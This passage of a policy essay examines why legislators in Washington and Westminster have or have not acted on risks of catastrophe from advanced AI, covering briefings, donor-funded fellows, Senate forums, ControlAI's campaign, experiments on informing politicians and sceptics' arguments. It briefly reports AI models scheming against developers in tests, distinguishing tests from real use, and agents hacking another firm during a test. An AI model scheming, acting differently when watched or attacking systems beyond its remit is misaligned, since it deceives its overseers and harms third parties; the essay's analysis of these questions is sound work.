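Demonstrations seem to impress members more than descriptions do. At another briefing, members of the same committee watched people use AI models whose safeguards had been removed to help plan a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called the demonstration "very scary" and said that guardrails were needed. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said Congress was "light years behind". Both were reacting to misuse, which is easy to show in a few minutes. Loss of control is much harder to demonstrate safely in a committee room, so members who learn mainly from demonstrations may understand misuse better than loss of control.

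AI products are now a source too. In the Penta survey of federal policymakers, six in ten used AI at least once a day. Hawkins reports that 42% used it for background research on policies and 40% for writing and editing. Daily use was higher among Republicans (69%) than among Democrats (57%), and 13% of Democrats avoided it entirely. A chatbot can help an office with three policy aides do its research, and can explain concepts such as instrumental convergence well. But the companies that Congress might regulate also train these systems. A busy aide who asks a chatbot for the arguments against an AI bill is unlikely to notice if the answer slightly favours the chatbot's maker.

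### Fellows paid by donors

In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, whose main funder was the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had long treated AI as a possible threat to human survival. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the findings, noted that it also had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

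A second article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, reported that AI and biosecurity staff funded by Open Philanthropy worked in all three Senate offices that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, had chosen to investigate AI. One biosecurity researcher called it "an epic infiltration". Critics' main complaints were that the staff drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as racial bias, and that strict safety rules would protect the leading companies from competition. Representative Ted Lieu wondered why these groups rarely asked him to regulate facial recognition.

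Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that taking catastrophic risks seriously did not mean dismissing other research. He said that people had called the group's pandemic work speculative before COVID-19, and that data about catastrophes that haven't happened will always be limited. He acknowledged that experts disagreed and said the arguments deserved to be weighed.

The dispute continued over the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places many of the fellows and began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the paper that it was a conflict of interest for people with such funding to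 help write AI rules. Horizon answered that it takes no policy positions, that it does not screen applicants for their opinions, and that the host office decides what a fellow works on. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

The critics are right that whoever pays for scarce expertise gains influence over what an office hears. A donor doesn't have to instruct fellows if it funds people who already find the subject important. But companies fund fellows too. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed six AI fellows in Senate offices with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Fifteen Horizon fellows are also few for a Congress of 535 members, and if they had the power that "infiltration" implies, Congress would probably have passed a frontier safety law by now. They more plausibly affect which risks senators discuss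 than how senators vote.

### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

Schumer, Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and Democrat Martin Heinrich made the most ambitious attempt to educate the Senate about AI. They began with three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023 and a classified one for the whole chamber. Between September and December they held nine private meetings, called Insight Forums, and invited every senator.

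The mix of experts varied between forums. Of the 31 participants at the first forum, 15 worked for companies and three for trade associations. The participants included Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, union leaders and civil rights campaigners, but only one university researcher. The eighth forum, on long-term risks, was more balanced. Seven of its 17 participants came from companies or investment firms. The rest included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for two decades. Andrew Ng, a prominent sceptic, also attended.

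The four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group reported that participants at the eighth forum "varied substantially" in how much they worried about catastrophe. Participants mostly agreed that managing the risk would take more research and collaboration. Several argued that work on present harms would build the institutions needed for later ones. Schumer had heard a similar split in October but did not dismiss the danger, telling reporters afterwards that when a risk is that severe, "we can't take the risk".

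The group published its roadmap in May 2024. It proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence. It encouraged companies to test their models and not to release any that fell short of industry standards. It left most questions about the gravest risks to committees, which it asked to work out when the law should require testing before release. It also asked them to define AGI, estimate how likely and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy. The senators had not drafted a bill to regulate frontier models.

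Little of the roadmap became law. The group had endorsed the CREATE AI Act, which would have given more researchers access to computing power, but Congress had not passed it when its term ended in January 2025. The closest match was the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It criminalises publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That December he signed a defence act that required the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including AGI.

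The forums are evidence against the idea that senators only needed to meet experts. They are weaker evidence against the ignorance explanation as a whole, because a meeting with 20 speakers is a poor way to learn a difficult argument, and Schumer lost his majority before the next Congress could take up the recommendations.

### When learning doesn't pay

The economist Anthony Downs described rational ignorance in 1957 to explain why voters know so little about politics. Learning takes time, and one vote almost never decides an election, so a voter can sensibly choose not to study politics. The same reasoning applies to a legislator. Studying an issue is worthwhile for her if *p* × *V* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that her understanding changes the outcome, *V* is how much she values the better outcome, and *c* is how much she values the time and effort that learning takes.

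Suppose, with invented numbers, that understanding AI policy takes a legislator 40 hours and that a good AI law is worth 10,000 hours of work to her. If her knowledge has a one in 1,000 chance of changing the law, studying is worth only 10 hours to her, and she should do something else. For a committee chair with a one in 50 chance, it is worth 200 hours. The theory predicts that knowledge will collect among the few members who can use it. AI tools reduce the time it takes to learn, but they don't give an ordinary member more influence.

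The calculation is less simple for a catastrophe, because *V* could be enormous. A member who thought AI might kill her children would value a good law at far more than 10,000 hours, and even a tiny chance of helping would justify a week of reading. Ignorance about extinction is therefore most rational for a member who already thinks extinction very unlikely, but she may think so only because she has never studied the argument.

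*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes an unnamed ranking member, the senior Democrat on a Republican-controlled committee, who fits this description closely. Asked about Coxon's warning, the lawmaker said "I think he's wrong" and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker admitted that Congress needed a better grasp of AI, but said "it would be a waste" for staff to spend time learning about it extensively when a select committee could "do that work for me".

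The lawmaker rejects the warning and also sees no point in studying it, so ignorance and disagreement are hard to separate here. Delegation can be reasonable. Congress relies on committees because nobody can master every subject, and most members follow colleagues they trust on most votes. But Congress had no AI committee when the lawmaker said this.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan AI panel in September 2026, and Lieu had privately suggested the idea to House Democratic leaders. Solender reports that House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had not decided whether to pursue it if his party won a majority. Some members disliked the plan because the panel might take work from existing committees, but most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support and a decent chance.

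In 2007 House Democrats faced a similar dispute over a select committee on climate change. John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, resisted losing control of the subject, and the new committee could hold hearings but not send bills to the floor. It helped that its chair, Ed Markey, also led an Energy and Commerce subcommittee, so he could use what he learned in a committee that wrote laws. In 2009 the House passed the climate bill he wrote with Henry Waxman, but the Senate never voted on it.

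## Do lawmakers act differently once they are informed?

Some lawmakers do act differently once they are informed. In Britain, more than a hundred parliamentarians have signed a statement about the risk of extinction after a campaign group tried to brief as many of them as it could. Experiments on other subjects show that informing politicians can lead them to support a bill or adopt a policy. The effects are modest, however, and the best evidence suggests they are largest among politicians who were already inclined to support the measure. Nobody has tested whether learning about AI catastrophe changes how legislators vote.

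### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow. She then emailed members she had no connection with, and more of them agreed to meet her than she expected. She kept writing to those who didn't answer and tried to end each meeting by asking for an introduction to a colleague.

García Martínez opens the 45-minute briefing by citing authorities before making her argument, because when a campaigner says that AI could cause extinction, listeners immediately ask how. She shows the 2023 statement and its signatories, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies. Some members remark that even Bill Gates is on the list. She then explains that developers train AI systems on data rather than writing their rules line by line, and that inspecting a trained system reveals little about how it works.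 She describes tests in which AI models schemed against their developers, and adds that makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft must show that their products are safe before the public uses them. She also brings press cuttings and a YouGov poll, done with ControlAI, in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release.

A member could therefore sign because Hinton and Altman are worried, without being able to explain why they are worried. García Martínez tries to prevent this by offering short phrases that members can repeat to constituents, such as "AI is grown, not built". But repeating a phrase is weaker evidence of understanding than explaining an argument in your own words.

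At the end, members are invited to support a statement of three short paragraphs, which lgonza and a co-author reproduce in an Effective Altruism Forum post evaluating the campaign. The first paragraph says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. The second praises specialised AI for science and medicine, and says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

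Someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction could still sign the statement truthfully, because it mentions extinction only in a report of what other people have said. Signatories do make the claim about security themselves. Members on both sides of the House could easily support the request for regulation, since Labour members had campaigned on that promise and opposition members could use it to criticise the government.

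About a third of the first 70 or so parliamentarians whom García Martínez briefed supported the campaign. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 supporters, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the Commons. ControlAI lists among its supporters Viscount Camrose, who was AI minister when Sunak's government was declining to legislate. Camrose knew about the subject long before the campaign began, so his signature is better evidence that politicians speak more freely out of office than that they lacked information. He is also now an opposition peer, so he risks little by pressing the government.

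Some supporters went further than signing. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and the risk of extinction, and a Commons committee approved another debate on advanced AI. On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of the campaign, tabled amendment NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped him draft it and has also written its own Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.

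NC12 would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The power would cover only emergencies reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on what might cause such emergencies, and the report would have to consider superintelligence. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored the amendment, and the House had not considered it when lgonza's evaluation appeared. Even if all 11 had signed the statement, they would make up only about a quarter of the MPs who signed it, though some of the others may never have been asked to back the amendment.

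### Why the campaign is not an experiment

Nobody can check whether the members who signed would have stayed silent without a briefing, so ControlAI's campaign is not strong evidence for the ignorance explanation. Members chose whether to attend, so those who came were probably already more open to the message. ControlAI also reports its own results, and a backbencher risks little by signing.

Many signatories apparently didn't need a briefing. According to the evaluation, about 48.5% of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. With just over 160 meetings, that implies roughly 80 signatures. The other 45 or so came from people who signed by email or before their meeting began. Emails from the public account for an estimated five to ten. The rest may have read the statement and agreed with it, or signed because a colleague had.

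The success rate seems to have risen, from one in three in the early meetings to almost one in two overall. The briefers had more practice by then, the list of supporters was longer, and AI was in the news more often. The two rates may also leave out different people, so differences in counting could explain some of the rise.

ControlAI could turn its next round of invitations into an experiment at little cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it chose half of the 650 MPs at random, invited only those for six months, and then counted how many in each half had raised superintelligence in Parliament. If a fifth of the invited MPs came, and a third of those spoke up as a result, there would be about 22 extra speakers. The share speaking up would be nearly 10% in the invited half, compared with, say, 3% in the uninvited half, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The comparison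 would have to include every invited MP, whether or not they came, to avoid self-selection. It would understate the effect if invited MPs passed on what they learned to the others.

The evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum addresses the narrower question of how fast ControlAI recruited supporters. It isn't independent. Its authors disclose that they belong to the Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and has some ControlAI staff among its founders, and that they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, conclude that it was at or near the top for speed, and recommend giving it more money.

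That ranking depends on which campaigns one counts. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, while ControlAI signed up about 46 in 16 months. The Pledge had big advantages, including a public that already favoured a referendum and Boris Johnson's support within ten days. ControlAI started with no contacts and a subject few members knew about, so its record is still impressive. But fast recruitment doesn't show that briefings changed anyone's mind.

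Another of the eight campaigns, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, did end in a law. It began in 2005 and called for binding climate targets. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 64% of MPs signed a parliamentary motion, and a climate bill was in the Queen's Speech 18 months after the launch. Signing such a motion commits an MP to very little, but signatures can still matter. ControlAI had the support of about 7% of MPs.

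### Meetings in Washington

Accounts of similar meetings in Washington contain fewer verifiable results. One advocate met with congressional staff 50 to 70 times in May and June 2023. He found them curious and open-minded, though another person with experience of Washington warned him that offices often hire staff who are good at seeming to listen. He thought he had mostly made them think more about AI risk and move it up their offices' priorities. Many asked whether he had draft legislation. He usually mentioned loss of control as one item in a longer list of dangers, so even an attentive aide may have learned little about it.

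Later campaigners have still met far more aides than members. ControlAI staff, working the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time jobs, briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in roughly nine months. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about the same time, and several hearings on superintelligence followed. The evaluation reports no comparable result for the United States. Aides can't sponsor bills, so what they learned still had to reach members, who have even less time.

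Legislators who accept the warning also want to know what to do about it. A British parliamentarian interrupted a ControlAI briefing to say that they could go home very aware of the problem and still have no idea how to act. García Martínez and her colleagues learned to suggest a next step earlier in the conversation. The aides who asked for draft legislation in 2023 wanted similar guidance.

### Experiments on informing politicians

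Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, report an experiment on AI policy. Working with a think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices and varied the message at random. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information, and some only described the think tank. Compared with the description alone, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. An office counted as engaged if someone clicked a link to read more, or registered for or attended a webinar.

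*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), an article about the experiment, mentions that one of the stories was about Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Emails about ethics and emails about competition worked equally well in both parties. Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to respond. This fits the ignorance explanation to a limited extent, because those with the least experience of the subject seemed the most willing to learn. But a click shows only brief interest, and the emails went out in late 2021, before ChatGPT, and were about ethics and competition, not catastrophe.

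*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 municipalities in Brazil. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, gave more weight to larger studies, and changed their beliefs when they heard the findings. A separate experiment tested whether information also changed what governments did. The researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, and those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters.

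This is the best evidence that ignorance alone can delay a policy. It is also a very favourable case, because reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and have few opponents, and a mayor can probably introduce them without building a coalition. Information is most likely to change policy when ignorance is the only obstacle. A frontier AI law faces other obstacles, because it imposes costs on powerful companies, its benefits are uncertain, and hundreds of people have to agree to it.

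*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) tested the approach closest to ControlAI's. Zelizer interned for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group in the legislature of an unnamed southern US state, and briefed 76 legislators one at a time over a month. For each legislator, he chose at random which pending bills to explain, so he could compare the same person's behaviour on briefed and unbriefed bills. Briefings raised the cosponsorship rate by 60%, which was about five percentage points because fewer than 10% of legislators cosponsored a typical bill. In a chamber of 99 members, that is about five extra cosponsors.

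When critical briefings told legislators that one bill contained a drafting error, they became less likely to cosponsor it or vote for it, so they were not simply agreeing with whoever briefed them. But information did little to convert opponents. It had its largest effect on legislators who were already inclined to support a bill, which widened the gap between supporters and opponents. If AI is similar, briefings will turn sympathetic members into active ones without persuading those who object to regulation or care more about the race with China.

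Legislators also learned from each other. Those who shared an office with someone Zelizer had briefed changed their positions too, and the effect was nearly 80% as large as that of a direct briefing. This happened only with bills that reached the floor, presumably because members look for guidance when they have to vote. In another experiment, a bipartisan caucus of new members discussed bills that it had picked at random. Support for those bills rose most among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Discussion among legislators may therefore reach members whom an outsider's briefing doesn't. However, Zelizer deliberately chose uncontroversial subjects, and AI regulation is becoming more controversial.

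### Who does the informing

ControlAI's staff are advocates, and Zelizer worked for the legislature. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether it matters who briefs lawmakers. In the same southern legislature, they randomly assigned some members to a briefing by a caucus staffer and others to one by a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who knew many of the members. Both gave the same information about veterans' bills.

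| Who briefed the member | Share cosponsoring the bill | Estimated effect, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.3% | – | – |
| Citizen advocate | 13.5% | −1.2 | 2.1 |
| Caucus staffer | 26.7% | +4.0 | 3.1 |

The estimated effect of the staffer is smaller than the raw gap because, by chance, the staffer was assigned more of the popular bills to explain. An effect of 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1 could easily be luck. It deserves some weight mainly because it is close to the five-point effect in Zelizer's earlier study. The advocate probably had little effect, since a true gain of five points would rarely produce an estimate as low as −1.2.

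Camp and colleagues also ran three experiments in a northern state, each with around 200 legislators. Professional lobbyists for colleges sent legislators information about education funding by email, and in one case also by post, and asked them to support the funding on Twitter. The information made no detectable difference, and hardly anyone tweeted with or without it.

These results are a reason to be cautious about ControlAI's figures. Legislators seem to discount information from people who want something from them, even when it is accurate. ControlAI's task differs in some ways, because its subject was new to most members, while the veterans' bills were already well advanced. Camp and colleagues note that lobbying may work better early on, when it can still affect which bills get written. An advocacy group helped write NC12, for example. But a legislature that wanted its members to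 understand AI risk would probably do better to have its own staff explain it.

### When politicians bend the evidence

Politicians interpret even information from a trusted source in light of what they already think. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) gave 954 Danish politicians figures on the performance of two suppliers of a public service and asked which had done better. There was only one correct answer, but politicians tended to misread the figures when it conflicted with their attitudes, such as a preference for public or private provision. Giving them more evidence made them rely on their attitudes even more, although the researchers had expected it to weaken the bias.

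The pattern was the same for schools, road maintenance and rehabilitation after surgery. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports that the results were largely similar for ordinary voters, so the problem is not limited to politicians.

AI risk leaves more room for this kind of reasoning, because there is no agreed correct answer and experts' estimates differ by more than a hundredfold. A legislator who distrusts regulation can respond to a longer briefing by finding more points to dispute. But many legislators have no settled attitude to losing control of AI, and so have no position to defend. Briefings should therefore work better before the parties take fixed positions. In the United States, Jacobson and colleagues already see signs that the early bipartisanship is fading.

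The Danish result also makes the disagreement explanation harder to test. A politician who gives the same objections before and after a briefing may have weighed the new evidence and found it weak, or may have barely taken it in. Asking the politician to state the argument fairly before rejecting it would help distinguish these cases.

### What officials say in private

If many politicians already worry about AI, they may need permission to speak more than they need information. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered some evidence of this in mid-2025. He recalled urging the other guests at a dinner to tell an elected official what they really feared about AI. The boldest suggested that it might help Iran with nuclear weapons. The official replied with much bigger worries, including that self-improving AI would wipe out humanity, in a process that could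 begin within three years. Soares also said that members of Congress had praised his forthcoming book on the danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but that none would endorse it publicly.

When ControlAI first showed its statement to a number of British MPs and staffers, they all predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". More than a hundred people did. The group was small, and the statement attributed the word to scientists and company heads, but people who worked in Parliament every day had still badly misjudged what its members would sign.

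Such misjudgements can keep a whole legislature quiet. Each worried member sees that no one else is speaking, concludes that the others are unconcerned, and says nothing, which gives the others the same impression. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The ignorance is about colleagues rather than AI, so another briefing on how AI works wouldn't correct it, but a public list of supporters might.

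The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small change in one person's willingness to act can determine whether a whole group acts. Suppose 100 worried legislators differ only in how many colleagues must speak out before they will. The first needs none, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first speaks, then the second, and eventually all 100 have spoken. But if the second legislator needs two colleagues instead of one, only the first speaks, and the other 99 look unconcerned even though they are worried.

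Research on how positions spread partly fits this picture. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, argues that changing one legislator's mind can lead others to follow. ControlAI's growing success rate and the signatures it won without a briefing are what we would expect if each new name made the next one easier to get. But members were also hearing more about AI from the news, which could explain both without any mutual silence.

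The testimony about private concern is weak. Soares gave no names, so no one can check his account with the official. Politicians who agree to have dinner with him are not typical, and he was promoting a book when he told the story. Some of his acquaintances suspect that officials tell supporters what they want to hear. García Martínez similarly says that the parliamentarians she meets are too polite to call a briefing a waste of time, so she ignores compliments and counts actions such as signing, making introductions or sponsoring events.

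Declining to endorse a book is also weak evidence of fear. Members of Congress refuse many such requests, and a member who admires a book that warns of near-certain extinction may still think the risk is only a few per cent.

An anonymous survey could measure mutual silence by asking legislators how worried they are about AI catastrophe and what share of their colleagues they think are equally worried. If half were worried but the typical guess was a tenth, publishing the result might change how they behave. Politicians who fear a leak might still give safe answers. Researchers can protect them by giving half of them four harmless statements and asking only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus one that says AI could cause human extinction. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of legislators who agree with the extra statement,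 without revealing any individual's answer to it.

That method needs far more people than most surveys of legislators reach. With 100 MPs, the estimate could easily be wrong by 40 percentage points either way, but a few thousand state legislators would be enough for a useful answer. Campaigners who hear politicians' private fears could also turn those stories into stronger evidence. They could write down the date and exact words, then give the records to a journalist who would ask the politicians to confirm them after leaving office.

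## Can a leader understand the warnings and still decline to regulate?

A leader can know the argument for AI catastrophe, consider it honestly and still conclude that a strict law would be a mistake. People who hold this view give four main reasons: the forecasts are too speculative to act on, early rules would miss their target, strict rules would help China, and existing law is already strong enough. Most of these reasons are much stronger against pauses, licences and shutdown powers than against audits and transparency rules, which several prominent sceptics support. Disagreement therefore better explains why Washington hasn't stopped anyone from trying to build superintelligence than why Congress hasn't passed a milder law.

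### Are the forecasts too speculative?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a careful case against planning around loss of control. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades, with people in control throughout. They know the opposing view well. Kapoor helped write the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and Narayanan was a senior adviser to it.

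Narayanan and Kapoor's argument starts from how organisations adopt technology. A company lets an AI system make important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. A cleverer system might pass such tests by pretending. In the full essay, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They say developers can detect deception by examining a system's internals and using other AI. A system that got through would still face the defences that protect banks and power grids from human attackers.

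Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero and that research could tell us. The asteroid YR4 posed this kind of risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different because no observation made today can reveal whether one will start. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust the probabilities that experts give for AI catastrophe, because forecasters have neither a record of similar events, as car insurers do, nor an exact model, as poker players do.

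Some argue that a liberal democracy should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A leader who took this principle seriously could put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still refuse to make companies get a licence to develop AI.

But a risk that is speculative in this sense can still be large. Astronomers kept watching YR4 because they didn't know whether it would hit, and they could expect to find out years before the possible impact in 2032. Nobody can promise a similar answer about AI before the danger arrives. The principle about freedom is also harder to apply when companies impose the risk on billions of people who never agreed to it.

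The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes the claim that AI is adopted cautiously. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and cites Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which declared itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update and was soon back in service. AI companies can also use a new model to build the next one before any hospital or bank has tried it.

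The events of July 2026 partly support that reply. OpenAI's agents hacked another firm during a test, before any customer had trusted them with an important decision, so AI can cause harm before it is deployed. But the attack fell far short of a catastrophe, and someone who sees misbehaving AI as an engineering problem would expect incidents like it.

In 2023 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave senators a historical argument for scepticism. Omaar, in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, recalled fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It didn't, and stopping the research would have been a mistake. But physicists had good reason to dismiss that fear, because cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without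 harm. There is no comparable evidence for superintelligence. Omaar herself said that policymakers can't know which experts are right, and proposed an institute to work out how to recognise human-level AI, watch for it and plan a response.

Other sceptics accept that extreme risks are possible but think other dangers deserve attention first. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) takes this position partly because researchers have limited resources, and it also mentions signs that AI progress had slowed. Seven months later, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The case for putting other harms first doesn't depend on slow progress, but it is weaker if progress is fast. It also supports different laws rather than none. As a reviewer for the legal journal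 Jotwell points out, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

The senior Democrat who told Solender "I think he's wrong" about Jacob Coxon distrusts extreme predictions in general. This is sensible for most subjects, since most predictions of disaster have failed. It is much less useful for extinction, because people can only look back on extinction warnings that turned out to be false.

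### Would early rules miss their target?

A legislature that acts before it understands a technology may regulate the wrong thing. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with phishing emails. Searching public profiles and drafting a persuasive message are innocent tasks, and the requests can look the same whether they come from a marketing department or a criminal. A law requiring developers to prevent all such misuse would either block useful work or fail. Email filters and security training would do more good. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on controlling dangerous materials and equipment.

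They worry even more about licences and other rules that keep powerful AI in a few hands. When many products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. Such rules also mean that only the few companies allowed to build these models can study them closely. Concentrating control may be necessary if superintelligence is coming, but otherwise it gives a few companies great power for no reason.

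House Speaker Mike Johnson makes a simpler version of this argument. In *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, Phifer (2026) quotes him saying that the companies "all have very different ideas" about guardrails and that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than they are to know the details. Europe's postponed rules on high-risk AI suggest he has a point about expertise. But aviation regulators know less than manufacturers about each new aircraft, and they still require proof that it is safe.

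Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks takes time to collect. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is worst for the risks with the least evidence. Evidence about fake media and cybersecurity is plentiful, but researchers studying risks from future systems rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. Bengio and colleagues conclude, using evidence from before December 2025, that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

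The dilemma is hard to escape. Suppose a rule that may prove unnecessary costs $10 billion a year, and the disaster it might prevent would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. If waiting a year adds a one in 10,000 chance of that disaster, the expected cost of waiting is also $10 billion. At one in 1,000, it is ten times as much. Nobody can measure which figure is closer to the real chance, and waiting may not do much to settle the question. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a reassuring test result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

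Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help whichever view of AI is right. These include transparency requirements for developers, reporting of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. California's SB 53 already contains the first three. A member of Congress convinced by their essay would therefore have reason to vote for a federal version of SB 53 and against a licensing system.

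Slower development would also ease the dilemma by giving evidence time to catch up. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. However, governments would have to impose the slowdown before that evidence arrived, so anyone who objects to early rules would object to the slowdown too.

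### The race with China

In September 2026, Johnson gave China as his main reason for opposing a moratorium on AI development. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports that he said stopping development would end the United States' lead and threaten the security of every American family. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports that he had told CNN that China would "overlap" the United States.

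The argument against regulation has three steps: whoever leads in AI will gain enormous military and economic power, China's government would use that power in worse ways than America's would, and an American law would slow American companies without slowing Chinese ones. A leader can believe AI is dangerous and still accept this argument. The essay *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with earlier inventions, but still opposes slowing down. It argues that because AI is so powerful, it is too dangerous for the United States to hold back its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

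Game theorists describe such a race with simple tables. The numbers below are invented and show how much an American leader values each outcome.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4 | 0 |
| US races | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome for this leader is that both countries hold back, and the worst is that she holds back alone. Her best choice depends on *p*, her estimate of the chance that China holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* to her on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. If she thinks there is an even chance that China will hold back, she should race, even though she would prefer that neither country did.

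Suppose a briefing convinces her that any race is more dangerous than she thought, and she takes one point off every outcome except mutual restraint. The threshold falls from two-thirds to one-half, so she needs less trust in China than before, but she still needs some. Informing leaders about the risk therefore might not change what they do.

If a leader wants to win above all else and values racing alone at 5 in the original table, racing is better for her whatever China does, and trust will not change that. Only a penalty for breaking an agreement, or a belief that nobody could control the winner's AI, would change her choice.

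So the argument from China is partly a belief and partly a constraint. How much a leader values each outcome depends on what she believes about AI and about China. But if she would stop once inspectors could confirm that China had stopped too, the lack of inspectors is a constraint she can't remove alone. Johnson seems closer to this position than to wanting victory whatever the consequences, because he told reporters that Trump and Xi should "make commitments to one another". His rejection of a transnational agency to regulate AI might make such commitments harder to check, but two countries can inspect each other without one, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their 1987 missile treaty.

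David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, is more pessimistic about China. ANI's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes him as saying China was "very unlikely to join a global agreement". The joint guardrails that Trump and Xi announced in November are only weak evidence against his forecast, because nobody can yet verify them.

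The argument that regulation would lose America's lead to China is also much stronger against a moratorium than against milder rules. In September 2026, almost a year after California passed SB 53, Trump said America was about a year ahead. If he was right, a month of mandatory testing before each release would shorten the lead to about 11 months, as long as companies could work on their next model during the testing. China also regulates its chatbot makers.

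Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries will race to the bottom on safety, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. They note that governments raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no comparable race in nuclear power. Their argument is reassuring about badly tested medical software, but it doesn't apply to an AI system that escapes human control, because the harm would cross borders. Their analysis also explicitly leaves out military AI.

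### Does existing law give the state enough power?

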